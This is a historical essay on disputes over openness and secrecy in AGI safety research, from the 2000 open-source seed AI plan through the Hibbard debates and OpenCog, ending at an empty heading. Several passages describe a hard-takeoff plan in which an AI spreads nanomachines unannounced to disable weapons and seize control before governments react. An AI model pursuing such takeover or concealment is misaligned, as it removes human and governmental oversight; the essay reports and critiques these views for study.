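# Openness and Secrecy in Safety-Focused AGI Research, 2000 to 2026

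## What was in dispute, and who was disputing it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Since 2000, people who expect someone to build AGI and think it could end human life have disagreed about how much of the work to share. Some have wanted to publish the research and give the programs away, so that many people can check them and no single group controls the result. Others have wanted to keep the research private, because careless or hostile groups can also learn from what is published. Several people and organisations have held both positions at different times.

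Capability research makes AI more able, and safety research makes it behave as its makers intend. Much research does some of both. For example, a method that gets an AI to follow instructions reliably makes it safer to use and a better product. A rule such as "publish the safety work and hide the rest" therefore leaves many cases undecided.

### What can be open or secret

The vocabulary comes from software, where open source code is code that anyone may read, use and change. In the early AGI debates, people also used "open source" for a way of working in which volunteers build the program together in public. A project can be open source in only the first sense if a closed team writes the program privately and then releases the finished code.

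"Open weights" is a newer term. A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer produces by training the model on data. A developer that releases open weights lets anyone download those numbers, with or without the code and data used to produce them. Anyone who has the weights can run and adapt the model but may know little about how to make another one.

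Code and weights are only two of the things that a group can disclose or withhold:

| What a group may disclose | What outsiders gain |
|---|---|
| Scientific ideas | Algorithms and findings, from which they must still build a system |
| Source code | A program they can run, study and alter |
| Trained weights | A working model on their own machines, which the developer cannot recall |
| Access to a running model | Use of a model on the developer's machines, which the developer can monitor, limit or end |
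| Level of capability | Knowledge of what the best system can do, and perhaps what its makers expect next |
| Safety methods | Ways to test and control their own systems, and a chance to find faults in the methods |
| Goals and plans | A basis for judging, supporting or opposing the project |
| Accidents | Warning of failures that they might otherwise repeat |

A group can be open in some respects and closed in others. Nick Bostrom wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that researchers at the leading companies of the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted their papers online, but released the code only some of the time. He called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", each a matter of degree. Even the most open laboratory could go further, for instance by running webcams and microphones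 all day so that outsiders could listen to its meetings.

A post from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, distinguishes technical information (papers, data, code) from strategic information (goals, forecasts, the membership of ethics boards). People who disagree strongly about sharing technical information often agree about sharing strategic information. Bostrom thought openness about goals was generally welcome, and openness about safety techniques was clearly good as long as it did not reveal too much else. He was less sure about openness on capability levels, because knowing how far a developer has got helps both outsiders and the developer's rivals prepare. He cited a simple model in which that knowledge makes a race more dangerous even if it reveals nothing about how to build anything.

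A single row can also cover different degrees of openness. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to releasing weights, in which a developer's evidence of safety determines how open a model should be.

### Who took part

The argument started on two mailing lists. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the Extropians as "techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians" who were active online in the 1990s. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. Prominent Extropians included Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for most of the period since.

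Yudkowsky started the second list, SL4. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. The name is short for "Shock Level 4", the top level of a scale that measures how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. In Nanotechnology Now's summary of the scale, virtual reality is at level 1 and human-equivalent AI is at level 3. Level 4 is the Singularity, the arrival of intelligence greater than ours and whatever follows from it. In *My recollection of how this all got started*, a former participant remembers AGI as the list's biggest topic, particularly whether it would be safe or dangerous by default.

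In the same year Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI (2013) said it changed its name mainly to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had bought the institute's annual conference. According to MIRI's own history, its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, but it now calls for a halt to AI development.

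Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in April 2024. Its researchers were philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists, and they supplied much of the theory that both sides used. The ideas the institute says it helped develop include information hazards (risks from spreading true information) and the unilateralist's curse (when any one of many actors can release something, the most optimistic one decides for all).

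Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who has spent his career trying to build AGI, is the most persistent advocate of openness in this history. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces a line of projects from Webmind in the late 1990s through the Novamente Cognition Engine to the open-source framework OpenCog and its successor, Hyperon. In it, Goertzel recalls wanting decentralised control, well before blockchains existed, to keep early AGIs "out of the hands of centralized entities with narrow goals." He still holds that view; in *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*, Shapira introduces him as believing that AGI is likelier to benefit humanity if its development is open and decentralised than if a few corporations, governments or militaries control it.

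The remaining participants build large AI models. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and now sells access to its GPT models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Volunteers formed EleutherAI online in 2020 to train language models and give them away. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Larger companies have released weights too. *Unbundling AI Openness*, a law paper, cites Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as a champion of releasing weights on grounds of innovation, access and security.

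### Three questions that decide for openness or secrecy

Most of the positions that these people have taken rest on their answers to three questions, about urgency, differential progress and recruiting.

The question of urgency is how soon AGI will arrive and whether some other danger will arrive first. If nuclear war or an engineered disease is likely to strike within a few decades, and a well-behaved AGI could prevent it, then delay is dangerous. Openness is attractive in that case because it probably speeds up the work by letting researchers build on one another's results instead of repeating them. But if AGI is itself the nearest danger, working faster leaves less time to make it safe.

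The answer also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, as Bostrom points out, so someone who cares mainly about people now alive has a strong reason to hurry if AGI could cure ageing. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that Max More, a leading Extropian, was still making this case in a debate with Yudkowsky that January. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would accept a long delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

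Secrecy is also more useful when AGI is close. If AGI is decades away, an idea that a laboratory hides today will have spread by other routes long before it matters. This suggests starting open and closing later, but Bostrom saw a drawback. One reason to favour openness is that it commits a project to sharing the benefits of AGI, and a project that can close whenever it likes has made no such commitment.

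Differential progress means advancing protective knowledge faster than dangerous knowledge. A group applying it would ask whether sharing each item would help safety more than capability. Bostrom gave two reasons why openness might help safety more, even though outsiders need to see a system to make it either safer or more powerful. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance, where they get frequent objective feedback, so an outside view corrects more errors in safety work. Outsiders also have less to gain from making someone else's product stronger, and may be more willing to work on safety as a public good.

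Other considerations point the opposite way. Safety researchers tend to publish already, so a general increase in openness would add less to their work than to capability work. Safety work may also be harder to divide among many scattered contributors. And an unusually careful group might lose some of that care by letting everyone in. On this last argument, Bostrom warned that most groups will think themselves unusually careful whether they are or not. It is hard to see how a group could judge its own carefulness, so differential progress is the easiest of the three premises to interpret to suit what a group already wants to do.

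A more practical question is whether openness or secrecy attracts the people a project needs. Researchers like to publish because publications build their reputations, and Bostrom expected this to matter most to the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. Volunteers on open source projects have a similar motive. A laboratory that forbids publication may therefore lose the best candidates to one that allows it, regardless of either laboratory's views on safety.

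A project that needs a lot of money faces a different pressure, because investors usually want something that competitors cannot copy. A public project attracts many would-be contributors, but that is a weak reason to work in public if only a few of them can do the work. The SL4 participant recalls that many people on the list came to believe AGI was dangerous and then found that they could not help. He blames poor reasoning more than a lack of intelligence: "we just didn't know how to think very good."

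The three answers need not agree. A laboratory might conclude that publishing papers speeds up its rivals and also that it cannot hire without publishing.

### Two assumptions in the background

People who gave the same answers to those questions could still disagree, because they pictured the arrival of AGI differently. For example, they differed on whether building it would take a few missing insights or a vast amount of computing power.

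Bostrom modeled the first case, though he called the model too simple to be realistic. Suppose that AGI needs *k* key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. Over *y* years, a lone researcher finds each idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A closed group of *n* researchers who pool their findings finds each idea with the larger probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*) and all of them with probability *q*^*k*. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to find every idea, and this advantage grows quickly with the number of ideas.

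Suppose, for illustration, a rate of 0.01 a year over ten years. The lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding one idea, but only about eight chances in a million of finding five. A group of a hundred is almost certain to succeed in both cases. If everybody publishes, the winner is whoever adds the last idea to a common stock, and a group's chance of doing that is roughly proportional to its size. The lone researcher's odds against the large group then improve from less than one in a hundred thousand to about one in a hundred. Whether someone welcomes this result depends on whether they trust small independent teams or fear that one of a thousand such teams will be reckless.

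If computing power is the obstacle, published ideas and code are not enough for a small team to build AGI. Openness then shifts influence towards those who can buy the most hardware, chiefly large companies and governments. Published weights are an exception, because anyone who downloads them benefits from training the developer has already paid for. Arguments about source code therefore do not necessarily apply to weights.

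Goertzel has leaned towards insight rather than computing power as the route to AGI. *Radical Futurism for Newbies*, a reading list on his website, includes his argument that a concerted effort on AGI could bring about a Singularity in under ten years. As late as 2023, he and colleagues wrote that human-level AGI would not come from "simplistic cognitive architectures", which they said included large language models. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic bet heavily on computing power, and they have got much further with language models than that judgement would suggest.

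The other difference was over how fast the last stage would go. In a hard takeoff, an AI jumps from roughly human to far superhuman ability in days or months, too fast for anyone else to respond. The mechanism the early debaters had in mind was a seed AI, a program that starts out less able than a human and improves its own design until it surpasses us. LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits the term to Yudkowsky. Each improvement makes the program better at finding the next one, so progress could accelerate sharply. How far this process can run is an open question. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) examines limits on computation that would restrict it.

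Others expected a gradual takeoff. Max More argued for a "Surge" instead of a sudden Singularity. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the point in blog posts in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world very quickly, while Hanson expected growth to be spread across many projects and the wider economy. MIRI later published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), in which "foom" is slang for a hard takeoff.

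On the hard view, publishing a nearly complete seed AI is reckless, since the first stranger to finish it may determine the outcome for everyone. A small lead is also valuable. Bostrom imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI works. A developer with a year's lead could finish the mechanism before rivals caught up, but one whose rivals had the same code could not.

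On the gradual view, sharing looks much safer because there is time to notice and fix failures, and many AIs of similar ability might keep one another in check. Bostrom doubted that they would. Having several AIs does not ensure that they act in human interests, and developers who all start from the same published code may build systems with the same flaw.

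## 2000 to 2001: a plan for open-source AGI, and why it was dropped

On 1 January 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then aged 20, announced to the Extropians list that he had a plan for reaching the Singularity. The announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), proposed using open-source AI development to start an AI industry and gave 2010 as the target date. The very long plan itself, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), covers programming languages, patents, fundraising and what to do if the effort came too late. Yudkowsky meant it as a description of how to change the future, not as a forecast, and he started his argument for working in the open from a deadline.

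### The deadline

Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. By this he meant machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. Such machines might run out of control, but he considered a war fought with them far more likely and more deadly. He argued that nanotechnological weapons would lack the built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely. He expected powerful organisations to develop these weapons as fast as possible and then use them for blackmail or attack.

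He estimated when each important technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, and recent laboratory results had led him to move his midpoint from 2012 to 2010 or earlier. He expected AI in 2020 and uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, in 2040. On these estimates, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI. He thought a determined effort could close that gap for AI, which was relatively easy to invest in and speed up, but not for uploading, which was too far behind. He therefore wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

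Yudkowsky was relying on a superintelligent AI for protection against nanotechnology. This gave him little reason to consider differential progress, because holding back capability research while safety research caught up would also delay that protection. He did want later versions of the software to have a safe goal system, but he also wrote that humanity could not "afford to be picky, at all" about what kind of Singularity it got.

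### Why the work had to be open

Yudkowsky did not believe that a private team could meet the deadline. He thought a mind would take more original programming than any single project could do with realistic funding, and that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would not be enough. His model was the World Wide Web, where a few people had designed the core technology and everyone else had supplied the content.

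Aicore, a shared architecture for AI programs, was the counterpart to the Web's core technology. It would supply general abilities such as planning and prediction, and other programmers would add modules for particular subjects, such as cash-flow analysis or computer code. Yudkowsky also proposed a new programming language, Flare, which would store programs and data in a single format that software could easily read, annotate and extend. An AI would eventually use Flare to inspect and rewrite its own code.

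Flare was to come first because it was easier to build and explain, and would bring in volunteers and credibility. Aicore's first market would then be helping programmers write and debug software. Yudkowsky put information technology at half of all capital spending in the United States, which would give companies a strong motive to adopt and improve Aicore. Their AIs would share useful techniques through a worldwide pool. Once AI programs could understand and optimise code, including their own, a research project called Elisson would turn the best version of Aicore into a seed AI.

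Open source was also a way to recruit people without paying them. Yudkowsky wrote that every brilliant idea drains a closed project's resources but attracts more programmers to an open one. He rejected venture capital because investors would probably insist on owning the architecture. The project would then have ten full-time developers instead of one developer and a thousand volunteers. He guessed that about $100,000 would start the project, and that it needed $300,000 available to be sure of surviving three years.

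Much of the plan came from Eric Raymond, a programmer whose essays explained why open-source projects such as Linux succeeded. From *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Yudkowsky took the point that users contribute designs as well as labour, and that they will not join until a project has something they can run. *The Magic Cauldron* warned that each obstacle to contributing drives people away, so Yudkowsky proposed a relaxed, "egoless" community. He also borrowed a business model in which companies give software away and sell support for it. He thought open source worked best for infrastructure, and he counted AI as infrastructure only because he expected a mind to divide into a common core and separate modules.

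Patents were the main legal threat. A US patent lasts 20 years, so if someone patented an algorithm that every mind needs, the nanotechnology deadline would pass before the patent ran out. Yudkowsky proposed a licence called "patentleft". It extended copyleft, in which an author lets others copy and change a program if they share their versions on the same terms. Anyone who developed a module that used Aicore's interface, linked to its libraries or ran under it would automatically allow open-source projects to use any patent on that module. Developers could still sell their modules and hide how they worked, but they could not stop volunteers from reinventing the method. If the licence failed in court, programmers overseas would write the disputed modules anonymously, and users' computers would download them.

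The patent rights would go to any open-source project, not just the nonprofit institute that Yudkowsky wanted to found. He feared that the institute's board might lose its nerve when the seed AI was almost ready, or impose unworkable rules on its design, so he wanted the engineers to be able to take the code and leave. For the same reason, he wanted the institute to publish its accounts and salaries, since "secrecy of information usually serves nobody but the people holding the secret."

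### What the plan kept quiet

This openness did not extend to the final step. When Elisson looked capable of improving itself past human level, the institute would run it on its own computers if they were powerful enough. Otherwise it would "quietly" rent the best available supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of perhaps two million dollars. Yudkowsky had once intended to spread this run across the internet, but he dropped the idea largely because such a visible project would invite protest and regulation.

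He expected a hard takeoff. With basic laboratory equipment, the AI might develop full nanotechnology within days. Its machines would spread unannounced until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. The institute would have to go public and hope for the best only if the AI stalled at about human level, which he thought unlikely. The public could therefore have read and worked on much of the code without learning that anyone was about to start the final run before the takeoff.

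Yudkowsky was also selective about publicity. He wanted to give the full argument to programmers and internet entrepreneurs, and a milder version to readers of science fiction and *Wired*. The institute would address the general public only when it had to, or when it could withstand a public fight. If the project could succeed without becoming a political issue, he thought perhaps it should. Articles for newcomers would leave out the most startling claims and point to websites with more detail. They could omit things but not lie, so that a reader who went on to the full account would not feel deceived. He doubted the idea would stay out of public view, because someone else would spread it if he did not.

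He also held back some technical information. He thought AI programs in widespread use, even ones less able than humans, could be nearly as dangerous as nanotechnology, but he was unwilling to list the ways this could go wrong, especially in public. He was also reluctant to describe Flare in detail in case someone released a poor imitation.

He had no such worry about AI. He wrote that anyone bright enough to build part of Aicore without his help was bright enough to do their own "navigation", his word for choosing actions by their effect on the future. On this view, publishing AI designs was safe because only people with good judgement could use them. He gave no evidence that technical skill and good judgement go together, and the case for publishing is much weaker if they do not.

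### From volunteers to a private team

The open-source plan lasted eight months. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the founders incorporated the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, and large parts of the plan were labeled "obsolete" from 1 September. In a note at the top, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute "does not currently plan to develop via an open-source method." A private research team would build the seed AI in three stages, and an AI industry might be unnecessary. He said he now understood seed AI better and might need fewer resources than he had thought. The original plan would remain as a fallback if the problem proved harder than expected.

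Yudkowsky's sense of urgency had not changed, but the same deadline was now a reason for a closed project, because he had revised his estimate of how many people the work required. An argument from urgency therefore favours whichever method looks faster, open or closed, and he had changed his mind about which that was before anyone had tested either one.

Some members of the Extropians list were unconvinced. In *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* (2000), one of them asked why "a small huddle of brilliant people" working in relative isolation was the best way to pursue such an urgent goal, when they could share their results and involve more people.

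Adrian Tymes made a more detailed objection in April 2001, when the institute was suddenly attracting publicity. *Re: Making HAL Your Pal* (Arctic Fox, 2001) quotes his post at length. Tymes, who had built complex systems, told Yudkowsky that publishing notes detailed enough for a stranger to build from was "a practical prerequisite" to building the system at all. He said one person could do the work alone in theory, but in practice would never finish. Writing for others would also force Yudkowsky to organise his thoughts, he argued, whereas keeping the design in his head would let him believe it was more complete than it was.

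Tymes gave the example of a plasma engine calculator he had posted to the list. He noticed an error in it only after posting it, and as far as he knew, nobody else had found the mistake. The story is good evidence that writing something up for others helps the author, but weak evidence that outsiders will improve the work.

Tymes thought that if Yudkowsky quickly gave interested people all the details he had, the result might be a Singularity around 2005 to 2010 with Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for AI that reliably benefits humanity. Otherwise, it might come around 2030 or later with unfriendly AI. Tymes put the chance that this choice would matter that much at a few percent at most.

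The institute did share some of its work. In *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, part of the same discussion, its co-founder Brian Atkins (2001) asked people to read and comment on its Friendly AI work, and suggested offering prizes for useful comments. Another member, Mitchell Porter, advised impatient volunteers to start their own projects, and thought that the more people did so, the better.

### The July 2001 exchange

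In July 2001 a list member using the name Reason asked why the institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where volunteers collaborated on open-source software. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, answered that the institute might open-source some of its tools but that the AI itself was the wrong kind of project. He gave three arguments, and Reason (2001) disputed each of them in a reply under the same title.

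Yudkowsky's first point was that open source works best when people already understand what they are building. Linux, for example, was not the first version of Unix. Reason thought that a nearly complete high-level design would be enough, and that any software project without one was doomed, whether open or closed source.

He also argued that volunteers are hard to attract without working code that does something impressive, and that a general intelligence might need a lot of programming before it could do anything. Reason replied that a half-finished tool, a demonstration or a framework with obvious gaps would attract programmers.

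Finally, open source suits loosely coordinated teams, and Yudkowsky expected AI to need a very close-knit one, particularly at the start. Reason agreed about the initial design, but in every project Reason had seen, at least 80% of programming time went to finishing things that someone had already specified and prototyped. The institute could design the framework privately and then invite the public to build components for it.

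This was close to what Yudkowsky had proposed in January 2000. He now rejected it and explained why in a second reply (Yudkowsky, 2001). He argued that coding a mind would demand "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team", and that the problem would grow as they worked on it. If some part could be neatly separated from the rest, he wrote, a part-time volunteer could write it within a closed project.

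Yudkowsky said he had changed his mind after reading Raymond, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the original plan already cites three of Raymond's essays and accepts that volunteers need running code. The larger change was in how he pictured a mind. He had justified open source by arguing that AI would divide into a core and modules, but he no longer expected to be able to hand out the important parts separately.

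All three reasons concern engineering, not danger. They explain why volunteers would be little use in building a seed AI, but do not justify hiding a finished one. They would also become weaker as the work became better understood and produced running code. The argument that published code might help a careless stranger build something lethal came later.

### What became of Flare and the targets

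Flare stayed open source because it was only a tool. The institute launched the project on 23 July 2001. The project's new leader, Dmitriy Myshkin, said in *Fwd: flare announcement* (Yudkowsky, 2001) that he looked forward to working with volunteers. The project page (Singularity Institute, 2001) offered Flare under the same terms as the Python language instead of the patentleft licence. The institute hoped the first line of code would be written in late August. The page said the prototype AI would probably have to use Python, since Flare was unlikely to be ready in time.

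The Singularity Institute had high hopes for the Flare language, and its *Goals of Flare* (2001) opens with the heading "Earth needs Flare". But Samantha Atkins (2001) objected in *Re: PROJ: Flare* that Flare's underlying format, XML, was designed for moving data between systems, and could scarcely think of "a more crippled way" to write something so sophisticated.

According to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of a Wikipedia article, the institute quietly shelved Flare within a year because it had decided that inventing a language for AI reflected ignorance of the underlying theory. Timelines gives 2003 as the year of official cancellation, so the work may have stopped well before then. Flare is a poor test of whether volunteers could have built an AI, since the institute abandoned it for reasons unrelated to how openly it ran the project.

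The forecasts from these two years were specific enough to check:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Flare becomes stable enough for AI work in one to two years and has a lasting open-source community in one to three | The institute shelved it within a year of launch |
| Aicore has a substantial number of users no sooner than four years after work on Flare begins | The institute replaced the plan with a private project |
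| Nanotechnology has a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with a midpoint of 2010 or earlier | Nobody had built atom-by-atom manufacturing of this kind by 2020 |
| A seed AI is ready by 2010, preferably 2005 (a target) | The institute missed both dates |
| The institute's AI surpasses humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 (a 2001 estimate) | It did not |

In 2005, Yudkowsky's preferred year for finishing, the institute was still tentatively choosing between C++ and Java for an AI it had not started to build in earnest. Tymes had predicted that a secretive project would never produce a working system, and this one did not. This only weakly supports his argument, because there is no sign that anyone could have built a seed AI from Yudkowsky's notes in 2001, no matter how many people had read them.

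Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has written critically about arguments for AI risk, used two of these failures in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He argued that Yudkowsky's expectation of imminent extinction from nanotechnology, and the hope that a small team would soon build AGI, showed a tendency to hold dramatic views too confidently. He acknowledged picking unfavourable examples, and that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast and had since disowned his writing from before 2003. Yudkowsky had also presented his development times as "wild guesses", and the institute had described its 2001 estimate as a guess that depended heavily on funding.

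The nanotechnology forecast is the more damaging error for the argument about openness, because the rest of the plan depended on it. Without that deadline, Yudkowsky would have had much less reason to accept whatever kind of Singularity came first, and more reason to ask what others might do with a published AI design. His prediction that AI would find an early market in helping people write and debug software has held up better, as programming is now one of the main uses of language models. But those models learn from data, whereas he expected to need a hand-built architecture that only a crowd of volunteers could finish in time.

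## 2002 to 2012: AGI itself becomes the danger, and secrecy a policy

Yudkowsky rejected open-source AGI in 2001 because he thought volunteers would be little use in building it. Over the next few years he came to see other people's AGI projects as the main threat to humanity. This gave him a reason to withhold both finished and unfinished work, since a careless group might use either to build something lethal. Yet the Singularity Institute helped fund an open-source AGI project during these years.

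### How the reason changed

In February 2002 Robert Bradbury urged fellow members of the Extropians list to choose open-source software, even if it did less. He knew of "no greater risk to humanity than a breakout amoral AI" that exploited closed programs. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Use of closed source software*, told him not to bother for that reason. He thought open-source security worked well against other humans but doubted it would make much difference to an AI. They were discussing how to defend against a dangerous AI, not whether published research might help someone build one.

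Yudkowsky later criticised himself in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* for noticing the problem of making AI friendly in 2001 but not saying "Stop". He wrote that this was because he did not realise "on a gut level, that Nature was allowed to kill me." He wore a seat belt, but he thought of humanity's future as indestructible.

In May 2003, Yudkowsky (2003) argued in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that hardly anyone would set out to end the world, and that the real danger was "people doing it by accident." He thought that someone with "truly insane amounts of computing power" might produce an AI by brute force without understanding it, and that nobody could make an AI friendly that way. He also doubted that written advice would help, because he could not write guidelines that would protect researchers who didn't understand enough to write them themselves.

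On this view, sharing helps capability much more than safety. A careless group can build an AGI by combining published ideas with hardware, whereas published safety advice is useful only to people who hardly need it. In 2000 Yudkowsky had assumed that anyone able to build part of an AI would also have good judgement. In 2003 he still believed that nobody capable of building a friendly AI would use it selfishly, but he no longer thought that only such people could build an AI.

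In 2000 the institute was racing against nanotechnology, and openness was a way to go faster. Now it was racing against other AGI projects, which openness might speed up. Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute, once compared its task to working out differential equations before anybody indifferent to friendliness worked out algebra. The institute had to solve the harder problem before others solved the easier one, so helping them left it less time.

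### Hibbard's case for public control

In his 2003 message, Yudkowsky was replying to Bill Hibbard, who developed scientific visualisation software at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) accused the institute of ignoring politics. The institute had argued that regulation was unnecessary because the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle safety well. Hibbard answered that history showed the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions.

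He also thought researchers would lose control of their ideas. Individuals would make the breakthroughs, but wealthy organisations would read about them, buy them or hire the people who made them. Governments might seize the work and forbid publication, as he said they had done with cryptography research in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers instead of $5,000 desktops, and their owners would build them to pursue profit or military power. Only a strong public movement, backed by an agency that monitored AI development, could make those owners protect everyone else's interests.

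Yudkowsky replied that the institute was a nonprofit and that he was "not for sale at any price." He also denied there was anything to fight over, because someone who could give an AI any set of values could also give it values that fairly represented humanity, and choosing a fair set was not the hard part. He argued that anyone who tried to build in selfish values would probably misunderstand the problem and die with everyone else. He therefore thought the important question was whether the builders were competent, not who controlled them.

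He then listed and rejected six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, including that everyone would have roughly the same AI theory, that AIs would enter society gradually, and that a government inspector could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. Hibbard (2003) replied in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that he had never claimed some of these things, such as that building safe AI was easy. But he defended the idea that knowledge would spread. He wrote, without giving examples, that "Important algorithms have proved impossible to keep secret for any length of time," and that even if this changed, powerful organisations would get the essential ones.

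Goertzel joined in and said the main disagreement was over takeoff. He said there would be time for regulation and careful peer review if people approached true AI gradually, but not if one radical insight set off a hard takeoff. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

In another message with the same title, Hibbard (2003) said he expected the first intelligent machines to take decades to build, and that it would then take years or decades more for intelligence to increase explosively. The first machine might be secret, but probably not for long, because its builders would be in a wealthy, open country with plenty of whistleblowers. A machine that valued human happiness would also not want to hide what was happening. He wrote, "It is hard to imagine a safe singularity created in secret."

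Hibbard also answered the objection that regulation would slow responsible projects and let outlaws get ahead. He argued that an outlaw project would have to hide its large computers, network use and staff, while a legal one could draw on major companies and perhaps on a government effort like the Manhattan Project. This argument is strongest if AGI needs a great deal of computing power, and much weaker if a small team with the right insight could build it on ordinary machines, as many on SL4 believed.

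Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. He said no advocate of regulation had yet managed this. Hibbard (2003) argued in the same discussion that unregulated AI was almost certain to be unsafe, so even a poor rule would be an improvement. He also drafted a regulation at the institute's request.

### Open source as a check on power

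Hibbard, who had asked for public oversight of AI in 2003, argued in 2008 that the designs themselves should be public. *Open Source AI* began with the problem of corruption. Modern societies depend on experts who act for other people, as legislators act for voters and executives for shareholders. Such agents may serve themselves, and the main protection is to let the people they represent see what they are doing. Hibbard argued that AI designers act for all of humanity "whether they like it or not", and that the law should recognise this and require them to publish their designs.

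Yudkowsky had said that nobody able to build a friendly AI would misuse it. Hibbard thought the stakes would tempt anyone.

Hibbard also argued that openness would help people find errors. Yudkowsky hoped to design an AI that provably stayed friendly as it improved itself. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had argued that nobody could prove what an AI would achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard did not think this helped. An AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, he argued, so a proof about its intentions would also require a proof about what it achieved there. Without a guarantee, he thought the next best thing was to have as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws. Even if a proof existed, outsiders could find mistakes in it and check that the program met its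 conditions.

His third, political argument was that an open design would reassure people that they, and experts they trusted, had a part in the decision. He was puzzled that the institute wanted strict constraints on AI design when its leader, in his view, had contempt for the politics needed to enforce them. He asked whether the institute meant to build an AI that took control of the world before governments could react. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 had described something close to that.

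Hibbard accepted that malicious or incompetent people might use an open design, but argued that benign people would build better AIs first and use them to stop the others. He thought democratic governments could win this race because they had the most resources and would have years to respond. His defence of openness therefore depended on a gradual takeoff, just as Yudkowsky's case for secrecy depended on a hard one.

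He also considered nuclear and biological weapons, where humanity had arguably gained from secrecy. He argued that an elite that controls such weapons has little to gain by using them, because they only destroy, whereas an elite that controls AI can use it to become richer and stronger and to stop anyone else from developing it. This is a good reason to distrust a secretive elite, but it also makes publication riskier, because the first group to finish the open design could shut out everyone else.

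Hibbard offered his own experience as evidence, though he called it anecdotal. In 1989 he had released Vis5D, which he described as the first open-source system for 3D visualisation. None of his fears about it came true, and strangers were surprisingly generous, while the users of a proprietary system in his department were mistrustful. This suggests that openness improves cooperation, but it is little evidence about misuse, since a visualisation program is not much use as a weapon. Hibbard did not change his mind, and in 2020 he gave an interview on the need for open-source AI, which is listed on his website in notes titled *The Reductionist Apocalypse*.

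### Goertzel opens his code

Goertzel began the period with a proprietary system, Novamente. In December 2004, he explained in *Artificial General Intelligence Research* (Goertzel, 2004) that he was funding it mainly by using parts of it in narrow AI products, which perform particular tasks. That gave him a commercial reason to keep the code private, but he disliked the arrangement and wrote, "This is not the right way to build a thinking machine." He wanted a small group working full-time on AGI, and hoped an impressive demonstration would attract the funding for it.

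He was much more open about the design. He had shown readers drafts of a 29-chapter book about it, which he planned to publish as a series. The complaints he listed from them were all technical: the system was too complicated, it lacked some essential learning algorithm, or its programmers had built in too many rules.

In January 2005 Yudkowsky wrote that "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die", and that otherwise he would be working for Goertzel "this instant". If Yudkowsky was right, any good ideas in Goertzel's books made them dangerous.

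Two years later Goertzel became the institute's director of research, and in 2008 he started the open-source OpenCog, using code from Novamente. The institute co-founded and partly funded the project. When a LessWrong member later asked how the two men had settled their argument, Yudkowsky said that each was "convinced the other is mostly harmless." Another member asked how much of this harmlessness came from sane thinking about the risk and how much from inability to build an AGI, and Yudkowsky replied that it was "wholly perceived impotence."

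He had not accepted Goertzel's case for openness, and he expected OpenCog, the open AGI project he was supporting, to fail. Supporting it also appealed to some potential donors, who had wanted to see the institute develop code. Someone at the institute later complained that OpenCog had made no noticeable difference to the institute's credibility. A critic pointed out that, even if OpenCog failed, the institute's support might help Goertzel and others raise money, and might suggest to outsiders that the institute did not take the danger seriously.

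A policy of publishing only AI designs that will not work is hard to follow safely, because someone must judge in advance which designs will fail, and a mistake would be irreversible.

### Goertzel's reasons, and their weak points

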